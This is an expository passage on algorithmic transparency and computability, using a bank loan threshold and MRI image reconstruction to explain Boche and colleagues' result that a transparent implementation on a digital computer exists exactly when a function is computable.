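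This is also why Kroll thinks an individual right to explanation does not remedy opacity. It leaves out effects on groups and barely changes the balance of power between a person and an organisation. He doubts that it even gives people a real understanding of their own cases, because a system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and people tend to believe a machine's output. If he is right, step 1 of the priority argument matters less than it seems, because the right that transparency makes possible would leave much of the original problem unsolved.

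Kroll wants transparency to cover much more than the calculation. He thinks disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. He would rather organisations disclosed their assumptions, design choices and reasons for believing that the system works.

His position is weakest when a machine learning system picks up something its designers never intended. He imagines a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed applicants because good clothes are correlated with income. He argues that reviewers should reject such a model because clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. But they must first discover that it relies on clothes. If the model were a neural network trained on photographs, the design documents might mention only "applicant's photograph". Testers could find the problem by changing the clothes in the pictures, but only if somebody thought to try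 it. Seeing which factors the model uses would help a great deal, as Boche and colleagues would expect. But a transparent implementation wouldn't be enough to reveal those factors, because even if a computer ran the network exactly as intended, its reliance on clothes could be just as hard to see.

Kroll also admits that the people who need design information usually can't get it, and that good audit data doesn't produce accountability if the authorities fail to act on it. Both points support Williams and colleagues, because an outsider who can't force the organisation to release the documents has to rely on its goodwill.

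Still, on his account, engineers have much more to do than implement a formula correctly. They can record the reasons for each requirement, keep tests alongside the code, make results reproducible and build in audit trails. Kacianka and Pretschner also treat accountability as something to design for. Even in 6G research, Fettweis and colleagues make support for audits one of their two most basic requirements, because most people will rely on reviewers and certifiers to judge whether a system is trustworthy.

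What the developer of Ana's loan system builds would depend on where they start. A developer who began with the calculation would make sure that the program never rounds 3.5 up to 4. One who began with Ana's likely complaint would also store the version of the formula in use that day, the source of the missed payment and the details that linked it to her name. The formula doesn't use any of this information, so a program could implement it perfectly without storing it.

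## What is a transparent implementation in mathematical terms?

Boche and colleagues define a transparent implementation as one that runs a rule on a given kind of machine without changing which output belongs to which input. On a digital computer, a rule has a transparent implementation exactly when it is a computable function. A neural network that nobody can interpret can therefore have one, and a very simple loan rule can lack one.

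### The function, the algorithm and the implementation

The definition starts with the problem, which mathematicians describe as a function f that assigns one output to each input. Boche and colleagues consider functions of real numbers, which are all the numbers on a continuous line, including those like π whose decimals never end or repeat.

Ana's bank uses two functions in turn. One calculates the score s from her income x, in tens of thousands of euros, and her number of missed payments m:

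s = 2x − 3m

The other makes the decision. It returns 1 (approve) if s ≥ 5, and 0 (refuse) if s < 5.

The inputs of f represent every factor that should determine the result, which is how the definition connects with algorithmic transparency. Nothing else, such as how the machine stores Ana's income, may affect the output.

An algorithm realises f if its steps produce the right output for every input. Several algorithms can realise the same function. To calculate Ana's score, one algorithm might multiply the number of missed payments by 3 and subtract the result, and another might subtract 3 once for each missed payment.

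An implementation puts the algorithm on a particular kind of machine. It is transparent if it doesn't change the function the algorithm realises. This condition matters because f takes real numbers as inputs and a digital computer can handle only finite strings of symbols. The real numbers therefore have to be translated into a form the machine can read, and the translation must not affect the result.

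### How a digital computer represents a real number

Boche and colleagues model digital computers as Turing machines. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape, with no time limit. According to the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a digital computer can, so a faster chip can't solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve.

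A Turing machine can calculate exactly with whole numbers and fractions, but it can never finish writing down π. It works instead with a series of approximations. A representation of a real number x is a sequence of fractions r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, which a Turing machine can generate and which satisfies

|rₖ − x| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ for every k.

So r₁ is within 1/2 of x, r₂ is within 1/4, and r₁₀ is within 1/1,024. This guaranteed error bound is essential because without it, the machine could not determine how close each fraction was to x, even if the fractions approached x.

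A number that has such a representation is called computable. Both π and the square root of 2 are computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are far more real numbers than programs. Boche and colleagues allow only computable numbers as inputs.

Each computable number has many representations. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* (Braverman, 2005) gives two for 1/3. One begins 0, 1/4, 2/8, 5/16, 10/32 and approaches 1/3 from below, while the other begins 1/2, 2/4, 3/8, 6/16, 11/32 and approaches it from above.

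Representing numbers by their ordinary digits causes a problem when a machine has only approximations to work from. Turing used binary digits in 1936 and published a correction the following year. Avigad and Brattka (2012) explain the problem in *Computability and analysis*. Suppose a machine receives the approximations 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and so on, and has to write the number in binary. If the number is slightly below 1/2, the first digit after the point is 0, and if it is slightly above, the digit is 1. The next approximation could always move off 1/2 in either direction, so the machine can't safely write even one digit.

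When inputs are given as sequences of approximations, an implementation on a Turing machine is transparent if it gives the same answer for every representation of the same input. The output is also a sequence of approximations, and two output sequences count as the same answer if they approach the same number, even if their terms differ.

A program that reads only the first approximation of Ana's income fails this test. Her income of 3.5 might arrive as 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and so on, which gives her a score of 4. It might also arrive as 4, 3.75, 3.625 and so on, since 4 is within 1/2 of 3.5. The program would then give her a score of 5 and the bank would approve the loan. Her income is the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because of how it was approximated.

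The requirement also covers the constants in a formula. Boche and colleagues use the example f(x) = ax + b, where the result must not depend on how the machine represents a and b. If one branch of Ana's bank stored the weight 2 as the sequence 2, 2, 2, … and another as 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, …, both would have to give her the same score.

Mathematicians required this long before anyone called it transparency. Avigad and Brattka point out that Turing's definition of a computable function makes sense only if the procedure is "extensional", meaning that two descriptions of the same number always lead to the same result. Otherwise, the procedure would not define a function.

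### Why transparent means computable

A function f is computable if a single Turing machine can turn every representation of x into a representation of f(x). In practice, given an allowed error, the machine computes how precise an approximation of x is required, obtains one, and calculates f(x) to within that error.

Ana's score is computable in this sense. Doubling her income also doubles any error in it, so the machine needs an approximation of her income twice as precise as the score it computes. To compute the score to within 1/1,024, the machine reads r₁₁, which is within 1/2,048 of her income, then doubles it and subtracts 3 for the missed payment.

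The proof linking the two ideas begins with Lemma 2.18 in Boche and colleagues' article: if an implementation on a Turing machine is not transparent, the algorithm does not realise f. In that case, some input x has two representations for which the machine's outputs approach different numbers. Since f(x) is a single number, at least one of the outputs is wrong.

Theorem 2.19 states that a function f has a transparent implementation on a Turing machine if and only if f is computable.

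- Suppose f is computable. Then some machine turns every representation of x into a representation of f(x). All its outputs for x approach the same number, so the implementation is transparent.
- Suppose a transparent implementation realises f. Then it turns every representation of x into a representation of f(x), which is the definition of a computable function.

The implementation has to compute f as well as give consistent answers. A program that approved every applicant regardless of income would be consistent, but it would not follow the bank's rule. Boche and colleagues therefore also require the algorithm to preserve the relation between inputs and outputs in the original problem.

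The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. An algorithm that gives the right answer for every representation is automatically transparent, so "has a transparent implementation on a digital computer" in effect means "computable". The theorem is useful because it lets Boche and colleagues apply decades of results about computability to questions about transparency. They use it mainly to prove that transparent implementations can't exist, notably for some general methods of image reconstruction.

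### Why the loan threshold fails

Ana's score is computable, but if it can be any real number, the decision based on it is not. The difficulty arises at a score of exactly 5, which the bank must approve.

Suppose that a Turing machine always makes the right decision. It receives a score of 5 as the sequence 4.5, 4.75, 4.875 and so on, in which each term is 5 − 2⁻ᵏ. This is a valid representation, because each term differs from 5 by exactly the amount the definition allows. The machine has to approve the loan at some point, and by then it can have read only a finite number of terms. Say it has read three. A score of 4.875 also has a valid representation that begins with the same three terms:

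| Term | Largest error allowed | A representation of 5 | A representation of 4.875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| r₂ | 0.25 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| r₃ | 0.125 | 4.875 | 4.875 |
| r₄ | 0.0625 | 4.9375 | 4.875 |
| r₅ | 0.03125 | 4.96875 | 4.875 |

The machine does the same thing whenever it reads the same terms, so it also approves the score of 4.875, which the bank should refuse.

Reading more terms doesn't solve the problem. If the machine approves after n terms, those terms are also consistent with a score of 5 − 2⁻ⁿ. That score differs from each of the first n terms by 2⁻ᵏ − 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than the permitted 2⁻ᵏ, so it has a representation that starts with the same n terms. The machine will therefore approve a score below 5. It can avoid this only by never approving the original sequence, but then it fails to approve 5 itself. By Theorem 2.19, the threshold rule on real numbers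 has no transparent implementation on a Turing machine.

Changing the rule to "more than 5" would not solve the problem, because the bank would then have to refuse a score of exactly 5, and approximations that approach 5 from above would cause the same trouble.

Even a machine that can inspect the program generating the approximations cannot compute the threshold rule for every score. Inspection helps with some programs, since anyone who saw that a program printed 5 − 2⁻ᵏ for every k would know that the number was 5, but it does not work for all of them. Avigad and Brattka describe a theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, which Ceitin proved independently, showing that such machines can compute only continuous functions, in which a small enough change in the input keeps the change in the output as small as one likes. The threshold rule is not continuous because it jumps from 0 to 1 at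 a score of 5.

The French mathematician Émile Borel had noticed the connection between computability and continuity by 1912, well before anyone had formally defined an algorithm. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) describes him as probably the first to have an intuitive understanding of computable functions on real numbers. Braverman gives a short proof that every computable function is continuous, using the same idea as the loan example. A machine produces its answer after reading finitely many terms of its input, so the answer has to be accurate enough for every nearby number that shares those terms.

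The problem extends beyond loans. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers, which are functions that sort inputs into a fixed number of classes. If the inputs fill a continuous range, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1, a classifier is computable only if it puts every input in the same class. More generally, a classifier is not computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close together, as "approve" and "refuse" do at a score of 5.

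The bank could add a third outcome. Suppose its program reads r₇, which is within 1/128 (about 0.008) of the true score. It approves the loan if r₇ is at least 5.02, refuses it if r₇ is at most 4.98, and sends anything in between to a loan officer. This program always finishes, and it never approves or refuses anyone wrongly. But for a true score of 5.02, r₇ might be 5.02, which the program approves, or 5.015, which it sends to the loan officer. The outcome depends on how the score is represented, so the program is not transparent. Boche and colleagues likewise find that adding a class to a classifier for inputs that belong to none of the known classes does not restore computability on a continuous range.

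### How serious is the failure?

A machine can reach the right decision in finite time for any score other than exactly 5. Borel observed that if two computable numbers are unequal, calculating both precisely enough will show that they differ. A score 10⁻³⁰ below 5 takes about a hundred terms to settle. The machine can't determine in advance how many terms it will need, and at exactly 5 it may read terms forever.

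Braverman is dissatisfied with a definition that treats this as a serious failure because, he writes, it makes it hard to tell whether an uncomputable function is difficult in some profound way or merely discontinuous at a few points. In *Computing over the Reals*, Braverman and Cook (2006) accept that no physical device could calculate a step function like the bank's exactly, because there is no limit to the precision it might need near the step. But they also see a case for classing such an easy function as computable. One could call a function computable if a computer can draw its graph to any requested precision. The bank's rule would then be computable, since its graph is two half-lines.

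Anyone can understand the rule "approve at 5 or more". The failure comes from requiring a machine that reads approximations to compare real numbers exactly.

For Ana's bank, the difficulty disappears if incomes are in whole euros. The program can then avoid approximations altogether and compare whole numbers. A score of at least 5 is equivalent to

income in euros ≥ 25,000 + 15,000 × number of missed payments.

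With one missed payment, Ana needs €40,000, so her €35,000 is too little. A Turing machine can check this exactly.

Because incomes are in whole euros, there are also gaps between the possible scores. A difference of €1 changes the score by 0.0002, so the highest score below 5 is 4.9998. Even if the machine received the score as a series of approximations, it could decide every case correctly by reading r₁₄, which has an error of at most about 0.00006, and approving the loan if r₁₄ was above 4.9999.

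Boche and colleagues' paper on classifiers contains a general version of this result. If the inputs are whole numbers within fixed limits, every classifier is computable, because a program can store a list of every possible input and its answer. For incomes up to €1 million and up to 20 missed payments, the list would have about 21 million entries.

This solution suits money, which already comes in whole cents. It works less well for a continuous quantity, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian, because rounding changes the problem. Boche and colleagues show that if the original function is not computable, no algorithm can reliably identify every input for which rounding leaves the answer close enough to the original. The threshold result therefore matters much more for systems that measure the physical world than for a bank that counts euros and missed payments.

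### A machine that compares real numbers exactly

The outcome also depends on the kind of machine. In *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers* (1989), Blum, Shub and Smale proposed the Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine, an idealised computer that treats each real number as a single object instead of a series of approximations. It stores real numbers, does arithmetic with them and compares them, all without error.

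The machine's program is a flow chart with four kinds of node: input, computation, branch and output. In a program for Ana's loan, the input node takes x and m, a computation node calculates 2x − 3m, and a branch node tests whether the result is less than 5. One branch leads to an output of 0 and the other to 1. The machine can handle a score of exactly 5 because it has the exact number, not just the first n approximations.

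A real number has only one representation on a BSS machine, the number itself, so an answer can't vary between representations. A function f has a transparent implementation on a BSS machine if and only if a BSS machine can compute f (Theorem 2.21, the counterpart of Theorem 2.19). A BSS machine can compute the threshold rule, although a Turing machine can't.

BSS machines have weaknesses too. They can only do arithmetic and comparisons, so they can't compute square roots, logarithms or trigonometric functions exactly. A Turing machine can compute all of these, in the sense that it can approximate them to any requested accuracy wherever they are defined and continuous. If the bank's score used the square root of income, a Turing machine could calculate the score transparently but a BSS machine could not. Neither machine is better in every case, and whether an implementation counts as transparent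 depends on which machine is specified.

BSS machines are also unrealistically powerful. Blum and colleagues show that, for any set of positive whole numbers, a machine with the right constant built in can decide whether a given number belongs to the set. The constant is a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if n is in the set and 0 if it isn't. To check whether 17 is in the set, the machine extracts the 17th digit. This works even for sets that no Turing machine can decide, because the constant's infinitely many digits contain the answer for every number.

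Nobody can build such a machine from digital parts, since digital memory can't hold infinitely many digits. Boche and colleagues treat the BSS machine as a rough model of analog computing, in which physical quantities such as voltages represent numbers directly. They doubt that anyone can build an exact version, because random noise in any physical process interferes with exact calculation. Theorem 2.21 shows that the impossibility result for thresholds comes from the way digital computers handle real numbers, but it doesn't mean that Ana's bank could buy such a machine.

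### What the definition leaves out

The definition requires fidelity to f but does not limit how complicated f can be. This matters most for neural networks. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies an activation function to each result. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged.

According to Theorem 4.1 in Boche and colleagues' article, a neural network is computable if its activation function is computable. The proof is that a network applies computable functions one after another, and any such composition is also computable. ReLU causes no difficulty, because its graph has a corner at 0 but no jump. The weights must also be computable numbers, which training on a digital computer always produces.

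The network therefore has a transparent implementation by Theorem 2.19. A network with billions of weights passes the test just as Ana's formula with two does, even if nobody can tell why it scores one applicant higher than another. Theorem 4.1 covers only running a finished network. Training a network to solve a given problem is a separate task that may not be computable.

If the bank uses a threshold to turn the network's score into a decision, the complete system fails the test on real-valued inputs. In their paper on classifiers, Boche and colleagues trace the failure to the threshold. Under the formal definition, the unreadable network is therefore transparent, but the threshold, which can be stated in one short sentence, is not.

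Suppose a bank numbers its customers and approves loans only for its directors' friends. It could encode the list of friends in the digits of a single constant built into a BSS machine. The machine would implement this rule with perfect transparency, because the bank's f really is "approve the people on the list", but an outsider reading the program would see only a long and apparently meaningless number.

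Boche and colleagues call their condition a minimum requirement and distinguish two cases. If f has an explicit formula, its inputs include every factor that determines the result. A transparent implementation then uses exactly those factors, so people can in principle retrace the decision. With deep learning, f may be unknown, because the developer has only an imperfect set of examples and may not have identified every relevant factor.

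That situation involves two functions. One relates applicants' circumstances to whether they will repay, and the bank doesn't know it. The other is the function the trained network computes. Theorem 4.1 guarantees that a computer can run the network faithfully, but it does not establish how closely the network matches the first function.

For such a network, Boche and colleagues call for further analysis of how the individual factors contribute. They have good reason to think this analysis requires a transparent implementation. If the output depended on how the machine happened to represent its inputs, an analyst studying the weights would be studying something different from the system that made the decision.

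Algorithmic transparency also requires that people can see the factors, but the formal definition of a transparent implementation involves only a function and a machine, not an observer. A bank could keep its formula secret and still have a transparent implementation of it. The definition also doesn't cover the accuracy of inputs such as the missed payment on Ana's file.

The condition is also probably not a minimum requirement in every case. The rule "approve at 5 or more" has no transparent implementation for real-valued scores on a digital computer, yet its factors are fully visible. Boche and colleagues could answer that every digital program must depart from the rule for some score, and that the published rule doesn't describe what happens there. But the bank could publish that too. For example, it could announce that it reads each score to seven approximations and sends close cases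 to a loan officer. The program would still fail the formal test, but applicants would know how the system treats them, including those whose result depends on an approximation.

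## Which problems allow a transparent implementation?

The decision on Ana's loan has a transparent implementation if the bank counts income in whole euros, but problems with continuous inputs may not have one. Boche and colleagues' main example of failure is image reconstruction, in which a computer builds a picture from indirect measurements. On a digital computer, two standard reconstruction methods have no transparent implementation that works in every case, although narrower versions of the task can have one.

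### Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner doesn't photograph the inside of the body. It records signals that each depend on many points in the body at once, and a computer has to work backwards from the signals to the image. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem and write it as

y = Ax + e

Here x is the list of N unknowns, such as the brightness of each pixel, and y is the list of m measurements. The matrix A is a table of numbers showing how strongly each unknown contributes to each measurement, and e is noise.

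Measurements cost time and money, so there are usually fewer of them than there are unknowns (m < N). Many different images then fit the same data. Imagine a scanner that takes one reading of two pixels:

y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the scanner's sensitivities to the two pixels. If both sensitivities are 1 and the reading is 1, the brightnesses of the first and second pixels could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each.

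The program needs some reason to prefer one image. A common choice is to prefer sparse images, in which most of the numbers are zero, because natural images become sparse after a suitable mathematical transformation. Basis pursuit does this by solving

minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε

The first expression, ‖x‖₁, adds up the absolute values of the unknowns. The second, ‖Ax − y‖₂, measures the mismatch between the image and the data, as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Basis pursuit therefore looks for the smallest total brightness that fits the data to within a tolerance ε. Square-root lasso has no fixed tolerance and instead adds the two quantities together, with a number λ that sets their relative importance:

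minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂

### Why a digital computer can't solve the general problem

Suppose the two-pixel scanner gives a reading of 1 and the tolerance ε is 0.1, so the image has to account for at least 0.9 of the reading. Basis pursuit gives these results:

| Sensitivity to pixel 1 | Sensitivity to pixel 2 | Brightness of pixel 1 | Brightness of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1 | 0.899 | 0 |
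| 1 | 1.001 | 0 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 1 | any split of 0.9 | the rest |

All the brightness goes to the pixel with the higher sensitivity, because that pixel needs slightly less brightness to account for the reading. A tiny change in the sensitivities can therefore move the bright spot from one pixel to the other. The bank's threshold caused the same kind of jump, but the bank chose its threshold deliberately, whereas this jump results from looking for the smallest total brightness.

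Theorem 4.5 in Boche and colleagues' article applies whenever there are at least two unknowns and fewer measurements than unknowns. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1/4, no Turing machine can solve basis pursuit for all matrices and measurements of a given size. The same is true of square-root lasso for any fixed rational λ between 0 and 5/4. Both results hold even though the machine only has to find one solution where there are several, as in the last row of the table. A problem has a transparent implementation on a digital computer only if it is computable, so neither method has one.

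Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, give the full proof. It relies on the fact that no program can determine, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop. Turing's work of 1936 established this. For the two-pixel scanner, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a machine could solve basis pursuit. When both sensitivities are 1, its answer splits 0.9 between the pixels, so at least one pixel gets 0.45 or more. Say it is pixel 2. (If it is pixel 1, swap the pixels in the remaining steps.)
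2. Pick any computer program. Set the sensitivity to pixel 2 at 1. Set the sensitivity to pixel 1 at 1 + 2⁻ᵠ if the program stops after q steps, and at exactly 1 if it never stops.
3. A machine can approximate this number without finding out whether the program ever stops. To get within 2⁻ᵏ, it runs the program for k steps. If the program has stopped by then, the machine has q. If not, 1 is close enough.
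4. Give both sensitivities to the basis pursuit machine. If the program stops, pixel 1 has the higher sensitivity and pixel 2 gets a brightness of 0. If the program never stops, the sensitivities are equal and pixel 2 gets at least 0.45.
5. Calculating the brightness of pixel 2 to within 0.1 would therefore reveal whether the program stops. No machine can do this for every program, so no machine can solve basis pursuit for every matrix.

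### How bad are the errors?

The failure can occur when inputs are moderate in size and well behaved. In the example above, every sensitivity lies between 1 and 1.5. Boche and colleagues prove that even for matrices and measurements below a fixed size, no computable function stays within 1/4 of a correct solution to basis pursuit on every input. For square-root lasso, the corresponding figure is 1/8.

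They also show that the failure can occur when every problem in the class is well-conditioned, which normally means that a small error in the input causes only a small error in the answer. The two-pixel scanner passes the standard test for good conditioning, though it hardly seems to fit that description, because the test compares the closest pair of solutions before and after an arbitrarily small change. When the sensitivities are equal, every split of the brightness is a solution, so one of them is always close to the new answer.

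The wrong image may still be nearly as good by the method's own standard. If the sensitivities are 1.001 and 1 and a program puts all the brightness in pixel 2, the total is 0.9 instead of 0.899, and the image fits the reading just as well. The scanner hasn't collected enough information to show which pixel is bright, and no computer can make up for that. The failure still matters for transparency, because the way the computer rounds a sensitivity could determine where a bright spot appears on a radiologist's screen, and you couldn't tell why from the formula or the patient's data.

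Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved in *The extended Smale's 9th problem* that no general method for inverse problems can reliably warn users about such cases. Their result rules out a warning that is always right, but a program can still give overcautious warnings. For the two-pixel scanner, it could flag every image for which the sensitivities seem to differ by less than 0.01. This would flag some correct images, but it would also catch every image with the brightness in the wrong pixel. Finding every near-tie among a million pixels would be much harder.

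Many programs solve these problems by improving an image step by step. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that the successive images approach a correct solution, but Boche and colleagues show that no digital program can always determine when the image is within a requested distance of it. Developers therefore decide when to stop using rules of thumb, which often work well but don't guarantee that the image is within that distance.

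### Training a network and running it

Neural networks have become the main tool for image reconstruction. A digital computer can run a finished network accurately, so the difficulty is in training. If an algorithm could train a network to any requested accuracy for every matrix, training the network and then running it would solve basis pursuit, which Theorem 4.5 rules out.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) had already studied this problem in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They first prove that accurate networks exist for basis pursuit and two forms of lasso. They then prove that an algorithm may be unable to find them. For any whole number K above 2, there are classes of well-conditioned problems with all of these properties:

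- No algorithm can train a network that is accurate to K digits. An algorithm that makes random choices, as most training methods do, can't succeed more than half the time.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no limit to the amount of training data it may need.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a limited amount of data.

Two kinds of network were tested on three classes of problem, with errors of roughly 0.3, 0.003 and a few millionths. In each class, both networks fell one digit short of the accuracy that the theory rules out.

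The theorem's practical importance depends heavily on K. A limit at the tenth digit wouldn't affect any medical image, while a limit at the first or second could hide a tumour. The theorem proves that classes of both kinds exist, but it doesn't determine which kind a particular hospital's scans belong to.

Colbrook and colleagues allow the algorithm more freedom than Boche and colleagues do. It can return any answer close to any of the correct solutions, and its answer can change when it receives a different approximation of the same input. Boche and colleagues require the algorithm to approach one fixed solution for each input, but they prove that it fails even under the weakest common definition of computability. The two results therefore support each other, although neither strictly includes the other.

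Real networks make serious mistakes in reconstruction. Colbrook and colleagues describe a 2019 competition run by Facebook and New York University, in which networks that scored well on standard measures of image quality sometimes failed to reconstruct small abnormalities. The organisers of the 2020 competition warned about networks that invented normal-looking structures. Boche and colleagues caution that the limits on computability they found may be unrelated to the instability of current networks. Poor training data or a badly chosen network could cause the same mistakes.

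Training can also fail when the underlying problem is easy. In their 2024 paper on classifiers, Boche and colleagues consider functions that some neural network represents exactly, so a computable solution exists. They prove that no single learning algorithm can recover every such network from examples. But they find that this obstacle can disappear if the learned network only has to be approximately right, which is all most developers want. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) similarly shows that, for a simple network with few layers, no algorithm can always find the weights that minimise its error on the training data, though a network with quite different weights might still produce good answers.

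### Narrower problems can escape

Theorem 4.5 concerns a single program that has to work for every matrix of a given size, but a hospital with one scanner may only need a program that works for that scanner's matrix. Suppose the developer of the two-pixel scanner knows that both sensitivities are exactly 1 and will never change. The program can then always put the brightness in pixel 1, which is a correct solution of basis pursuit for every reading. A computer can calculate that brightness to any accuracy, so this version of the problem has a transparent implementation. The general problem is hard because the program receives the sensitivities as inputs and must determine which is larger.

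Real scanners are more complicated, and somebody has to measure their sensitivities. Still, the example illustrates the trade-off Boche and colleagues describe between generality and trustworthiness. A developer who restricts the inputs can use special properties of the remaining cases that a program for every case can't rely on. Boche and colleagues suspect this trade-off is unavoidable within their framework.

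Colbrook and colleagues identify useful restrictions for imaging. The image must be approximately sparse at several levels of detail, and the measurements must distinguish such images from one another. The two-pixel scanner fails the second condition when its sensitivities are equal, because the same brightness produces the same reading whether it is all in pixel 1 or all in pixel 2. Colbrook and colleagues show how to choose MRI measurements that very probably satisfy this condition.

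Under these restrictions, an algorithm can construct a FIRENET (short for "fast iterative restarted network"). One part of its error shrinks exponentially as the network gets more layers. The rest is proportional to the noise in the measurements and to how far the image departs from the assumed sparsity. This guarantee concerns the distance from the true image, which presumably matters more to a patient, and not the distance from the exact solution of basis pursuit. So a developer can sometimes give a useful guarantee without transparently implementing the original formula, provided that the assumptions about the images are right.

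### Would a different kind of computer help?

The Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine, the idealised computer that handles real numbers exactly, does better. It can compare two sensitivities directly and determine which is larger, however close they are. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, obtained the results that their later transparency article uses:

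| Problem | Turing machine | BSS machine |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit with real numbers | Not solvable | Solvable |
| Squared lasso with real numbers | Not solvable | Solvable |
| Square-root lasso | Not solvable | Not solvable unless the machine has an added square-root operation |
| Basis pursuit with complex numbers | Not solvable | An approximate version is solvable |

Squared lasso replaces the mismatch ‖Ax − y‖₂ with its square, which removes the square root that a BSS machine can't calculate. This change makes no difference on a Turing machine.

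For basis pursuit, Boche and colleagues rewrite the problem as the minimisation of a polynomial and use an existing algorithm, which they say may take impractically long to run. A machine that has only arithmetic and comparisons also seems unable to output some of the solutions. Suppose a scanner has three pixels, measures the first two separately with a sensitivity of 1, and ignores the third. If both readings are 1, basis pursuit gives each measured pixel a brightness of 1 − ε/√2. With other sensitivities, the number under the root depends on the inputs, so the machine can't store the root in advance. It could describe such a brightness indirectly, for example as the solution of an equation. The positive result therefore seems to need either this looser kind of output or the same added operation as square-root lasso.

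The complex case matters because MRI relies on the Fourier transform, which uses complex numbers. A complex number has two parts, and calculating its size requires a square root. Boche and colleagues avoid the square root by replacing the total brightness with a polynomial that stays close to it within a limited region. The machine first checks that the solutions lie in that region and stops if they don't. But Boche and colleagues have no bound on how far the new solution is from the original. The machine would be a transparent implementation of the replacement formula, which might produce a noticeably different image.

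All of these advantages depend on exact inputs. Colbrook and colleagues' theorem applies to BSS machines that receive only approximations, and even to machines that can determine whether any program stops. The two-pixel case shows why. If the machine must produce an image knowing only that each sensitivity is within 0.001 of 1, either pixel could have the higher sensitivity, and no amount of computing power can determine which. A BSS machine in a hospital would face the same problem, because a scanner's readings contain noise and its matrix usually comes from calibration or a simplified physical model.

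Boche and colleagues acknowledge that no such machine exists, but point to growing research on neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the structure of nervous systems and often combines digital and analog parts. In the 2024 preprint of the transparency article, they argue that a move towards partly analog computing "seems inevitable", to save energy and to make systems trustworthy.

The energy argument is stronger than the transparency argument. A digital computer uses energy for every operation and for moving data between its memory and processor, and neuromorphic designs can avoid much of that movement. The transparency argument relies on exact arithmetic, which noisy physical components don't provide. Unlike digital computing, analog computing in general has no accepted mathematical model. An analog chip might well save a hospital electricity, but the BSS theorems don't show that it would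 make the images more trustworthy.

### Do the theorems matter if computers never use real numbers?

An engineer might object that a theorem about infinitely precise real numbers seems irrelevant, because sensors have limited precision and programs store a limited number of digits.

The 2024 paper by Boche and colleagues addresses this objection using quantization, which replaces a continuous range of values with a fixed set. In its simplest form, a program keeps a fixed number of decimal places. The limits on classification then disappear, as they did for Ana's loan, and a developer can at least partly overcome the limits on training. The objection is therefore correct for the finite problem.

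Even a finite problem can be impractical. A scanner that took only 100 readings, each with 1,000 possible values, could produce 10³⁰⁰ different inputs. A program that stored an answer for each would count as a solution in computability theory, but nobody could build it. Developers would need a faster method and would have to check that it gives the right answers.

Quantization also doesn't guarantee that solving the finite problem solves the original one. Suppose the two-pixel scanner's true sensitivities are 1.0001 and 1.0004, and the program rounds to three decimal places, storing both as 1.000. If it breaks ties in favour of pixel 1, it puts all the brightness there. That correctly solves the rounded problem, but basis pursuit with the true sensitivities would put all the brightness in pixel 2.

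Whether a transparent implementation is possible depends on what the program is supposed to calculate. If the specification consists of the rounded numbers and the rule for ties, the theorems are no obstacle, and anyone with the same data can reproduce the image exactly. If the specification is basis pursuit for the physical scanner, the difficulty remains, but in the step from the scanner to the rounded numbers. Even if the developer published the precision and the tie rule, the radiologist would still need to be told when two pixels were too close to decide between.

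## What can engineers make transparent in a working system?

Engineers can keep records of how they built a program, make its results repeatable, and log each decision in enough detail for someone else to recalculate it. If the model is small, they can also make its rule readable, but they can't yet do that for a large neural network. Their employer usually decides what outsiders may see.

### The rule, the code and the run

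In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) asks what can stay hidden even from an expert with full access to a system, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the rule a program follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data used.

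For Ana's loan, functional transparency means knowing the bank's formula and threshold. Structural transparency means also knowing which parts of the banking software apply them, so that a person would notice a step that rounded her income. Run transparency means knowing which income and payment record the program received on the day she applied.

Creel argues that each of these can exist without the others. When cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same mathematical model in two standard software packages, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed, even though everyone knew which model the packages were supposed to calculate. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the computer's memory, so a run can go wrong even when the rule and the code are correct. With climate models, programmers have often made so many patches to keep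 the parts working together that nobody can state a tidy rule for the whole program.

Neither the formula nor the code would show the false missed payment on Ana's file. Making both transparent would not help Ana unless engineers also kept a record of the run.

### Getting the same answer twice

Computers usually store numbers with fractional parts in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition may therefore round the result, so the total can depend on the order of the additions.

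Suppose a computer rounds each result to three significant digits, and a scorecard gives an applicant 123 points for one item and 0.4 points for each of two others. The bank approves anyone who reaches 124. If the computer starts with 123 and adds 0.4, it rounds 123.4 to 123. Adding the other 0.4 gives 123 again, so the bank refuses the loan. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 123 and rounds 123.8 to 124, so the bank approves the loan. The exact total is 123.8, so the refusal is correct.

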